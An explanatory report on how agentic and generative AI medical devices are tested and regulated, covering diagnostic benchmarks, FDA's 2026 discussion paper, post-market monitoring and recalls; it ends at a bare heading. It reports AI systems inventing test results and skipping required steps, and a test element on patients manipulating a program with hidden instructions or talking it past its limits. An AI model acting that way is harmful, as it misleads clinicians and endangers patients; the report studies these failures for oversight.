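Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) uses one language model, rather than several, to play five doctors. The first keeps a list of likely diseases, the second chooses tests, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes. Because the same model plays all five, they may miss the same things.

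In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description of the patient. MAI-DxO then asked questions or ordered tests, one round at a time, until it committed to a diagnosis. A separate language model had the full case and revealed only what MAI-DxO requested. If the published case did not include a test, this model made up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate.

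Another model marked a diagnosis as correct if it was close enough to the published one that treatment would stay largely the same. The researchers set the price of each doctor's visit at $300 and took most test prices from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

| 2025 results | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
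| MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble of several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and in practice they could have referred such cases to specialists. The researchers also barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources, because the answers were online. The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems did at least as well on those as on the full set.

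A newer evaluation, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, replaces these 2025 scores. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the complex cases, while physicians solved 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. MAI-DxO therefore still outperforms physicians who can use references, but by less than the 2025 figures suggested.

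Neither version of the study measured patient outcomes. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes the results as coming from "research settings". The next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital whose records Bedi and colleagues used. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that the study will test triage in emergency waiting rooms. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare MAI-DxO's assessments with those of physicians who examine the patients independently, but that Microsoft gave no start date.

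### When more agents help

Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, argues that most of MAI-DxO's performance comes from the underlying language model, not the orchestrator. For strong models, the 2025 results largely support this. With no budget limit, the orchestrator improved o3's accuracy by a statistically insignificant 3.3 percentage points, though it cut the cost of tests by 40%. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

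The ensemble significantly improved on o3's accuracy. It ran several panels independently and then chose the best diagnosis, so one panel's mistake did not necessarily determine the result.

*MDIA* (2026) reports a second positive result, from its developers' own tests on 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots. The multi-agent version scored 0.617 and a single-agent version 0.578. The margins of error overlap, and the two scores come from different releases of the software, so other changes could account for part of the gain.

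*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) tested several designs on real cancer cases. The best design used agents that could create their own subagents, followed by a fact-checking step. For some models, though, adding web search or dividing the work among agents made the recommendations worse. Even the best design made many errors. In a sample of ten recommendations from one model, the researchers found about 75 errors, of which 12 (16%) were missing pieces of advice.

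### How one error leads to another

An agent working in a patient's electronic record may need dozens of steps to complete a task. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents on 100 tasks adapted from real requests by primary care doctors for specialist advice. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), these tasks take 27 tool calls on average. Even if each call were 99% reliable and errors were independent, all 27 would succeed only 76% of the time.

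In one PhysicianBench task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to advise on a patient whose adrenal glands produced too little hormone. It retrieved the relevant records but left a recorded diagnosis out of its output. It then took a raised laboratory value as evidence that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased, when the cause lay elsewhere. It therefore recommended fludrocortisone, which the patient did not need and which can cause high blood pressure and low potassium. Checking only whether the tool had returned the right records would not have caught these errors.

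Newer models also skip necessary steps when they reach a correct diagnosis. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but met all the criteria, including those for necessary questions and tool use, in only 29.4%. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did no better. A manufacturer that reported only diagnostic accuracy would hide this difference.

Error rates also don't measure how serious the errors are. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an agentic system on the records of real patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The system made errors in 57 of 469 answers (12.2%), while experts disagreed with each other on 64 (13.6%). But 33 of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' disagreements. The software failed in only two cases. The other errors looked like ordinary answers, so a monitor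 that checked only for crashes would have missed them.

The original mistake can be hard to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by general-purpose agents outside medicine. An error typically passed through five recorded steps before producing a visible symptom. In 26 runs, a second, independent fault contributed. Clinical agents may behave differently, but an investigator who looked only at the last step would often blame the wrong component.

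### The same patient, a different answer

A language model's average score can stay nearly constant even when its answers vary from run to run. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol answered two sets of clinical questions five times with identical settings. The overall score barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but the scores on 15% to 30% of the questions varied between runs, depending on the set and the method. The answers may have varied even more, because two different answers can earn the same score.

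One run through a large test set may therefore give regulators a reliable average but little information about how consistently the tool treats an individual patient. Even repeated runs can miss important differences if researchers record only success or failure. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that earlier work on clinical agents did not compare the orders themselves between identical runs. If an agent ordered double the correct dose in one run and nothing in the next, a success rate would count both simply as failures.

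### What a manufacturer should test

Bedi and colleagues conclude that regulators should require evidence on the whole system and not rely solely on the accuracy of its components. Their results support this, since no first-stage score predicted that Best of Breed would do so badly. The FDA's draft guidance and most other documents on AI devices already focus mainly on the finished product.

The study also shows why component tests are useful. The overall accuracy of 67.7% showed that something was wrong, but the researchers needed the coverage figures and the counts of invented results to identify the problem. The most useful component tests were run inside the combined system, where GPT-4o's coverage had dropped and Gemini received incomplete information.

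A manufacturer could learn a lot by replacing one component at a time and rerunning the whole system, as in the comparison between GPT-4o and Claude. The researchers tested 26 of the 512 possible combinations of eight models in three roles. A manufacturer would not need to test them all, because it needs full evidence only for the combination it sells. For tools whose answers vary from run to run, it should also repeat some cases and compare the actual recommendations.

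These experiments are weaker evidence about systems that run narrow, locked models in a fixed sequence, such as IDx-DR. A lesion detector cannot order a test or make up the test's result, although poor input can still make its output less accurate.

### Do device rules fit agents?

Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* that medical device rules in the United States and Europe fit AI agents poorly. The article is a comment piece in *Nature Medicine* and has no legal force. According to the press release, published by the German science news service idw, agents are more autonomous and adaptable than earlier medical AI, cover a wider range of tasks and can carry out complex workflows on their own. In it, Freyer calls for rules to "evolve beyond static paradigms".

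MIRA, a research agent developed partly at Freyer's university in Dresden, can choose from more than 85,000 options across 11 tools, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. No manufacturer could test every sequence of those options. In a simulation based on real emergency records, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly and physicians 78.1%, but it requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for physicians. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) stressed that MIRA was a research development, not a system used in hospitals.

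Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents* summarises four remedies that Freyer and colleagues propose:

- **Enforcement discretion:** regulators would extend this policy to agents for a time.
- **A non-device category:** some systems with a medical purpose would fall outside the device rules.
- **Voluntary alternative pathways:** manufacturers could choose another route to market alongside the existing ones.
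- **Adaptive oversight:** regulators would rely less on a single approval before sale and more on evidence from actual use.

The first is the easiest to introduce, and the FDA already uses it for some decision-support software. The second would be harder in the European Union, where lawmakers would probably have to change the legal definition of a device.

The article seems to have had no published reply, but regulators and lawmakers have since moved in different directions. Britain's national commission recommended staged authorisation, which is close to adaptive oversight. The European Union kept agents within its existing approval system and created a code for notified bodies competent to assess "Agentic AI". Some of the same researchers extended the discussion to intensive care in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026).

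Freyer and colleagues are right that a fixed list of tested functions suits a narrow detector better than an agent that chooses its own steps. That justifies adding evidence from real use, but not asking for less evidence before release. Bedi and colleagues found, using only stored records, that Best of Breed invented test results for about one patient in seven. If adaptive oversight replaced such a test instead of adding to it, doctors would have to find the fault while treating patients.

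## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative and agentic devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper whose scope includes agentic systems. The paper has no legal force, and the agency describes it on its web page as neither draft nor final guidance. It sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal powers it would need. Anyone could answer the paper's 26 questions until 19 October.

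Many of the questions concern combined systems, because a generative device has many parts that can change. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these devices accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs and perform several subtasks. Their models, prompts, search methods and guardrails may also change over time.

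A hypothetical program for repeat prescriptions shows how the FDA's ideas might work in practice. A language model supplied by another company reads a patient's request, fetches the latest blood results, sends the dose to a checker that applies fixed rules, and prepares the prescription.

### The two-axis risk grid

The first axis of the FDA's grid is how independently a function acts. It has four levels, and the prescription program could operate at any of them:

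- **Non-directive information:** the program shows a doctor the patient's latest kidney results.
- **Action-directing information:** it recommends renewing the medicine.
- **Action under supervision:** it prepares the prescription, and a doctor approves it.
- **Fully autonomous action:** it sends the prescription to the pharmacy without asking anyone.

The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, as given by Innolitics, some outputs are only information. Of these, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin (which is what UpDoc does), ranks high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

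A combined system's position on the grid can depend more on its configuration than on its models. A hospital could move the prescription program from the third level to the fourth by turning off the doctor's approval, without changing any component. The program's position on the second axis depends on the medicine, since a wrong renewal is usually less serious for a skin cream than for a blood thinner. A manufacturer would therefore need evidence for the riskiest use that its settings allow.

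The FDA would judge an output by what it does, not by how the company labels it. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. A long chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction, so the agency would assess realistic conversations rather than single answers. It would count both too little and too much caution as errors, because a program that sends everyone to the emergency department also causes harm.

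*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the existing standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Less human oversight raises the probability that an error will reach the patient.

### Objections to the grid

The most detailed industry objections are in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber is a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and suppliers of foundation models. It supports using two axes but argues that the FDA has not given companies a consistent way to place a device on either one. Two companies could describe similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples from different fields of medicine.

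The paper also warns against sharp boundaries, where a small difference in description leads to a much heavier burden. Companies might then design their products to avoid crossing a boundary instead of to reduce risk. For instance, the maker of the prescription program could add an approval button that doctors click without reading, just to stay at the third level.

These two requests are hard to satisfy together, since clear criteria tend to create boundaries. The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum, which avoids some sharp boundaries but gives companies less certainty. Worked examples of borderline cases would probably help most, because the published examples are mostly easy cases.

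The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients are riskier than functions for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that the safeguards between the output and the clinical decision matter more than who the user is. A tool that collects information for a patient's next appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The Chamber's argument is fair for the first tool, because a clinician will see the information before anyone acts on it, but it does not address the FDA's concern about the second.

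According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the grid does not show whether a function is a device, how much evidence each position calls for, or how the positions relate to classes I, II and III. The Chamber asks the FDA to keep classification separate so that the grid does not become a second classification system by default.

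### Testing the configured device for competence

No company can test every question a patient might type. The FDA proposes an approach borrowed from medical training, where examiners don't test doctors on every case they may meet. A company would first run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, and then confirm the results in more realistic clinical conditions.

The benchmarks would apply to "the final user-facing device", in the configuration the company intends to sell, and "not the foundation model standing alone". A high medical exam score for the supplier's model would therefore not be enough. The prescription program would have to be tested with its own prompts, search component, dose checker and guardrails in place.

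The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Element | What the tests would cover | How the prescription program might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Time taken to escalate; false reassurance; too much or too little escalation | It renews a blood thinner for a patient who mentions black stools |
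| Staying within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, gradual drift; needless refusals | A patient talks it into supplying sleeping pills |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | It treats withdrawn advice as settled |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, interactions, special populations | It overlooks a pregnancy |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, alternative explanations, stopping too early | It never asks why the tablets ran out early |
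| Quantities and measurements | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values | It accepts an adult weight of 7.2 kg |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, overreliance by users | The patient misunderstands "twice daily" |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs, long conversations | The same request succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday |
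| Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | It misreads requests from people who write poorly |
| Agentic skills | Planning, tool errors, human checkpoints | It sends a prescription after a blood-test search has failed |

Most of these abilities depend on more than one component, so a bad score on quantities would not show whether the language model or the dose checker caused it. Each score also applies only to the configuration tested, so the company has to record the model, prompts and tools used.

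### Who sets the exam and who marks it

The FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could run benchmarks, maintain the test data or judge the answers. Shared tests would let reviewers compare products, but public tests have known weaknesses. The questions may have been in the foundation model's training data, most products may score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes them, and the cases may not resemble real patients. The first problem is worse with a third-party model, because the device's manufacturer usually can't inspect the training data. Keeping the test cases secret would help, which is a reason to let an outside organisation hold them.

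The trade association AdvaMed objected to a similar idea in an earlier consultation, RAPS reported. It argued that outside laboratories could duplicate much of the FDA's work and might lack the context to judge a product properly. A laboratory that only held the questions and ran the tests would need less context than one that decided whether the product was safe.

The judges would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same rule to a language model used as a judge. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, welcomes that and suggests that people could label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and leave the rest to a model trained on those labels. That would save a lot of labelling, but even an independent company's judge can share the device's errors, a problem the MHRA calls circularity. Experts would therefore also have to check a sample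 of the answers the judge had passed.

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, which may confuse companies that have to document their tests in an ordinary quality system. Verification also needs a specification, and the FDA does not explain how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz argues that this question should come before the discussion of tests.

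In its comments, the Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants companies to list the tasks that the device must perform safely, such as recognising when to escalate. The FDA already ties the evaluation to intended use, so the dispute is partly about wording. The Chamber was making a different point, but its list would give a manufacturer something to verify if it included an acceptable error rate for each task.

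### Five ways to confirm performance in the clinic

Benchmarks cannot show how patients and staff will use a device. The FDA describes five forms of clinical confirmation, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk:

1. **Retrospective evaluation**, in which the company runs the device on stored inputs from real patients, with synthetic cases where real data is scarce.
2. **Shadow deployment**, in which the device works on live cases but staff do not see its outputs.
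3. **Standardised patients**, played by trained actors.
4. **Clinician adjudication**, in which clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from.
5. **A prospective study**, in some cases a randomised trial.

A prospective study might not be necessary for every device. The Chamber asks for examples of when shadow deployment would be sufficient, which is not obvious for an agentic system. If the prescription program orders a blood test in shadow mode, nobody draws the blood, so no result comes back. Shadow deployment then shows only the program's first decision, not how it would have handled the result. Simulated records could supply the missing results, but the evaluation would be somewhat less realistic.

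Open-ended answers also need a standard of comparison, and the FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The median is an achievable target, though a device that only reached it would do worse than about half of clinicians. Digital Health Insights says it is unclear how such a standard would fit with legal liability for harm.

The agency also asks how large these studies should be. Suppose doctors make the wrong decision on 4% of repeat prescriptions, and the company wants to show that its program's error rate is less than one percentage point higher. If the two are equally good, a standard comparison needs about 6,000 requests for the doctors and another 6,000 for the program to have an 80% chance of showing this. Allowing a difference of two points would reduce the number to about 1,500 each, but would also allow a program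 that makes up to 50% more mistakes than the doctors.

### What an agent would have to demonstrate

The FDA does not propose separate rules for agents. It notes that some agents may not be devices, and asks whether extra evaluation or oversight is needed for those that take many steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. The paper's tenth benchmark element covers three skills.

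The first is planning within limits. The prescription program might be allowed to renew an existing prescription for up to three months but not to change the dose. A good test would include cases where breaking the limit is the easiest way to finish the job, such as when a patient's usual tablet strength is out of stock. The test should also record what stopped the program, because a new language model might not follow an instruction in its prompt, whereas the limit will still hold after a change of model if the prescribing tool rejects every changed dose.

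An agent can easily detect a tool error such as a crashed search, but it is less likely to detect that a search has returned a normal potassium result from three years ago or from another patient with the same name. Testers can insert such errors and count how often the agent stops, tries again or requests help.

The third skill is stopping for a human decision before an irreversible action. Suppose a clinic gets 200 requests a day, each with four steps, and a doctor needs 20 seconds to check a step. Checking every step would take almost four and a half hours a day. Checking only the last step, in which the program sends the prescription, would take about 67 minutes and still let the doctor stop an error before it left the clinic. But the doctor can catch the old potassium result only if the approval screen shows its date.

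A reversible action can also become irreversible with time. The clinic can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it, but after that it can only phone the patient. The manufacturer would therefore have to decide where each checkpoint belongs and retest the whole sequence after adding a tool.

### When a supplier changes the model

A generative device can change because its manufacturer updates it, a model evolves during use, or the supplier of a foundation model releases an update. The FDA is considering a range of controls, from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect, with a predetermined change control plan as one option in between.

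Manufacturers also have to find out when a supplier updates its model. The agency asks how they should detect and assess such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. A contract can require the supplier to give notice and let the manufacturer stay on a fixed version for a time. The software can also check the version name each time it calls the model, and stop if the name has changed.

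Neither method is complete. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that foundation models can influence when a device refuses to answer, what content it allows and how it formats its output. A supplier might adjust a content filter without changing the version name. Formatting changes can also affect safety. If the old model wrote "3" in the dose field and the new one writes "three", the answer is still correct, but the dose checker may find no number and skip its check.

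Regular tests of the whole program could reveal such changes. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly test would be sufficient. Suppose the prescription program normally gets 5% of test cases wrong. Each night it answers 300 cases drawn at random from a large collection, and the company investigates if it gets 26 or more wrong. Even if the error rate stayed at 5%, this would happen by chance about twice a year. If an update doubled the rate to 10%, the test would detect it on the first night about 80% of the time. If the rate rose to only 7%, the test would have about a 15% chance of detecting it each night and would take almost a week on average.

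A total score can also hide a serious fault in one type of task. If only three of the 300 cases involve blood thinners, the program could fail all three without triggering an investigation, so the company would need separate limits for the program's most dangerous tasks. After detecting a change, the company could repeat the original benchmarks on the new version and compare the results, though patients might already have received answers from that version.

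### A confidential file on the foundation model

A manufacturer that uses another company's model often lacks the information about it that an FDA reviewer wants. One way around this is the FDA's existing master file programme, through which a model developer could voluntarily send confidential information to the agency and let device manufacturers refer to it in their own submissions.

According to Innolitics, the information could include:

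- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- its known failures in healthcare, and its benchmark results for different groups of people
- its guardrails
- the developer's commitments to give notice of updates
- whether audit logs are available.

The last two items would help manufacturers handle supplier changes and trace outputs. If a supplier promised notice of changes, the manufacturer would know when to retest, and it could use an audit log to identify which version answered a particular request.

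A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The manufacturer would still have to prove that its finished device was safe and effective. A file on the prescription program's language model, for example, could not show whether the dose checker reads the model's output correctly.

Suppliers may see little reason to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". Healthcare may be a small part of a supplier's business, and preparing a file and updating it for every version takes work. A supplier might also worry about attracting more attention from a regulator. Innolitics argues that a file could be a selling point because it would make customers' devices easier to clear. This argument would be more persuasive if manufacturers could easily switch to a supplier that had a file. European law requires suppliers of most general-purpose models to give some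 of this information to the companies that build on them.

Confidentiality should make suppliers more willing to file, but it also means the manufacturer might never see what the file contains. If the file described a tendency to confuse two similar drug names, the FDA would know about the fault, but the company responsible for controlling the risk might not. A better arrangement would keep the architecture and training data confidential but tell manufacturers about known failures and updates.

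### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The most contested proposal is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for stronger monitoring. The FDA describes three ways to monitor:

- **Repeated benchmarking** against the standards the device met before release. This can reveal a changed model, but a fixed set of cases will not show that the clinic's patients have changed.
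- **Clinician review** of a sample of real inputs and outputs. This covers real patients, but rare errors may not appear in the sample.
- **Drift detection**, which looks for gradual changes in performance.

It also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work.

Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company that has not yet sold anything, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics works for companies that would benefit from lighter requirements, but its point about versions is sound for a device built on a model that may change every few months. The financial argument is weaker. A company that cannot afford one study may also struggle to pay for years of clinician review, and if the money ran out, its device would already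 be in use.

Suppose the prescription program handles 10,000 requests a month. To show with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one dangerous error per 1,000 requests, the company needs about 3,000 test requests without any such error. If the FDA accepted 300, the company could rule out only a rate above 1%, which would still allow up to 100 dangerous errors a month.

After release, clinicians might review 2% of the requests, or 200 a month. If the true rate of dangerous errors is 1%, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one in the first month, assuming they recognise every one. By the end of that month, about 100 patients will have been affected. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is only 18% in the first month and 91% over a year, during which about 120 patients would be affected. Monitoring therefore best replaces testing when errors are common or do little harm. For dangerous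 errors, the company could have doctors check the first 3,000 prescriptions before the program sends them, which would provide evidence from real use and let doctors catch errors before they reach patients.

It is also uncertain whether the FDA would go through with the exchange or could enforce it. Lenz notes that FDA guidance on premarket approval and De Novo devices already lets manufacturers use data collected after release to answer some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option in practice. Current quality rules call for new verification when the manufacturer changes the design, which does not fit a model that gets worse without a deliberate change. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers, while the ideas for testing before release appear to fit existing processes.

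Industry's earlier position is another obstacle. Healthcare Dive reported on more than 100 comments that the FDA received when it asked about monitoring AI devices in use. Patients wanted stronger reporting, but device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules. Companies cannot reasonably ask for less testing before release and also resist binding duties afterwards, because patients would then bear the extra uncertainty and get nothing in return.

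### Who should be responsible

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and medtech companies. The American Hospital Association and the Chamber both sent their recommendations on the last day for comments. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

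Provider groups pressed the agency to hold technology companies responsible for a device's safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is convincing for the design and testing of the device, because a doctor who approves 200 prescriptions a day cannot investigate how a language model behaves with rare drug combinations.

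It is less convincing for what happens afterwards. The clinic may be the only party that knows it has turned off the approval step or connected a new source of blood results. The FDA asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, which suggests it does not expect manufacturers to do it alone. The agency also has limited influence over who pays when a patient sues, which is largely a matter of state law.

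"Technology companies" can also mean either the manufacturer of the prescription program or the supplier of its language model. The manufacturer chose the model and can test it within the product, but the supplier knows how the model was trained and when it will change. A voluntary master file would leave legal responsibility with the manufacturer, so a provider group that wants suppliers to share it would need to ask for binding duties on suppliers.

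The proposed tests may also leave out neurodivergent patients. In the blog post *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, objects that the FDA never mentions neurodivergent users. The proposed subgroup tests cover demographics, dialects, accents and literacy, so the agency could add these users without changing its framework. Adding them could matter for conversational devices, which might, for example, underestimate severe pain when a patient describes it in a flat, literal way.

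### From discussion to rules

In August, Covington warned that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents came years later. Since Covington's warning, the agency has announced plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 and would be much faster than it moved after the 2019 paper.

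FDA decisions on individual devices may set precedents before then. Covington points out that the first predetermined change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress gave them a specific legal basis. Special controls could have a similar effect, as they did after IDx-DR. The first company to get a De Novo authorisation for a new kind of generative device could help decide which benchmarks, supplier notices and checkpoints its competitors have to provide.

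## Monitoring after release, and hospitals that join tools together

US manufacturers are legally required to monitor their devices after release, whether or not the FDA decides to accept less evidence before release. Most of these duties begin when somebody notices a problem with a particular patient or product. They work less well when a tool slowly gets worse, or when two tools work correctly alone but not together.

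### What manufacturers must already do

The quality regulation requires manufacturers to collect feedback, handle complaints, control products that don't meet their specifications, and make improvements. The most frequent findings in inspections under the regulation's 2026 version included problems with risk management, outsourcing and purchasing, and complaints and feedback, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

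A separate binding regulation covers adverse events. A manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. User errors and poor labelling can count as causes. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is optional for them.

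If a manufacturer corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the FDA within ten working days. The agency generally calls this a recall, even if the company only sends a software update.

### Why a slow decline may never lead to a report

Suppose a hospital uses software that flags bleeding on head CT scans. The hospital scans 1,000 patients a month, and 20 of them have bleeding. At first the software flags 18 of the 20 on average, a sensitivity of 90%. The hospital then buys new scanners, and the average falls to 17, or 85%. The extra missed patient each month looks just like the two the software already missed. A radiologist reads every scan and will probably still find the bleeding, only later, so nobody has an obvious reason to file a report.

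Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give another example of this problem in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that result alone doesn't show a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, something is wrong. A database of single events cannot show that pattern, and drift is not in itself a reportable event.

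Faults between components can also go unreported because each component is working as designed. Suppose the hospital renames its head-scan protocol, and the software that forwards the scans does not recognise the new name. The detector receives no scans and raises no alerts. Since the detector has not malfunctioned and the forwarding software has followed its settings, staff may treat the problem as an ordinary IT fault. If the delay harms a patient, the hospital has to work out which manufacturer to notify, even though each can truthfully say that its own product works.

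Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on important changes to their training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. This would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but not with the renamed protocol unless the hospital told the manufacturer about it.

### What the adverse-event reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 with a set of 823 cleared AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a glucose meter with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. Companies classed 91% of the 943 reports as malfunctions. Only two reports concerned deaths, and neither family indicated that the device was to blame.

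None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. About the person reporting, 73% did not record whether they were a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for medical devices in general. A missing location matters for a combined system because the fault may exist only in one hospital's configuration.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, of which 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), focused on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In about three years before the maker added AI to TruDi, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received reports of at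 least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured.

That increase deserves an explanation, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries. More surgeons may have used the system, or users may have reported more of its faults. The FDA had not confirmed the reports, and it warns that such reports cannot establish a cause. The current owner says no credible evidence links the system to any injury. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and their cases were still open when Reuters published its findings in February 2026.

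In two other cases, the manufacturer's investigation moved the blame from one part of a system to another. A patient received a negative result from HeartFlow's analysis of the heart's arteries, then had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. Medtronic examined 16 reports that its heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way the data appeared on screen. These are the companies' own findings. Even if they are correct, the analyst and the display helped produce the results, so the product can still be at fault when the model is not.

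### What the recalls add

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled. They counted 182 recall events, but one fault could produce several events because they counted each recall number once for every device it covered. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices.

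However, AI devices may be recalled less often overall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 5.8% of cleared AI devices and adverse events for 5.2%, both lower than the rates for other 510(k) devices. Both studies can be right if AI devices have fewer recalls but tend to have them early. Many AI devices are also new, so there has been less time for late recalls. Companies also fix some software faults through updates that they do not label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count these updates.

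Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A later study by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, gives weaker support. It found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, with a rate of 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the clearest remaining link was between recalls and devices whose public documents left it unclear whether there had been such a study, and that link could be due to chance.

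For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues also found no matching problem report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. They matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some, but anyone relying on these public sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

### Which component failed, and which version

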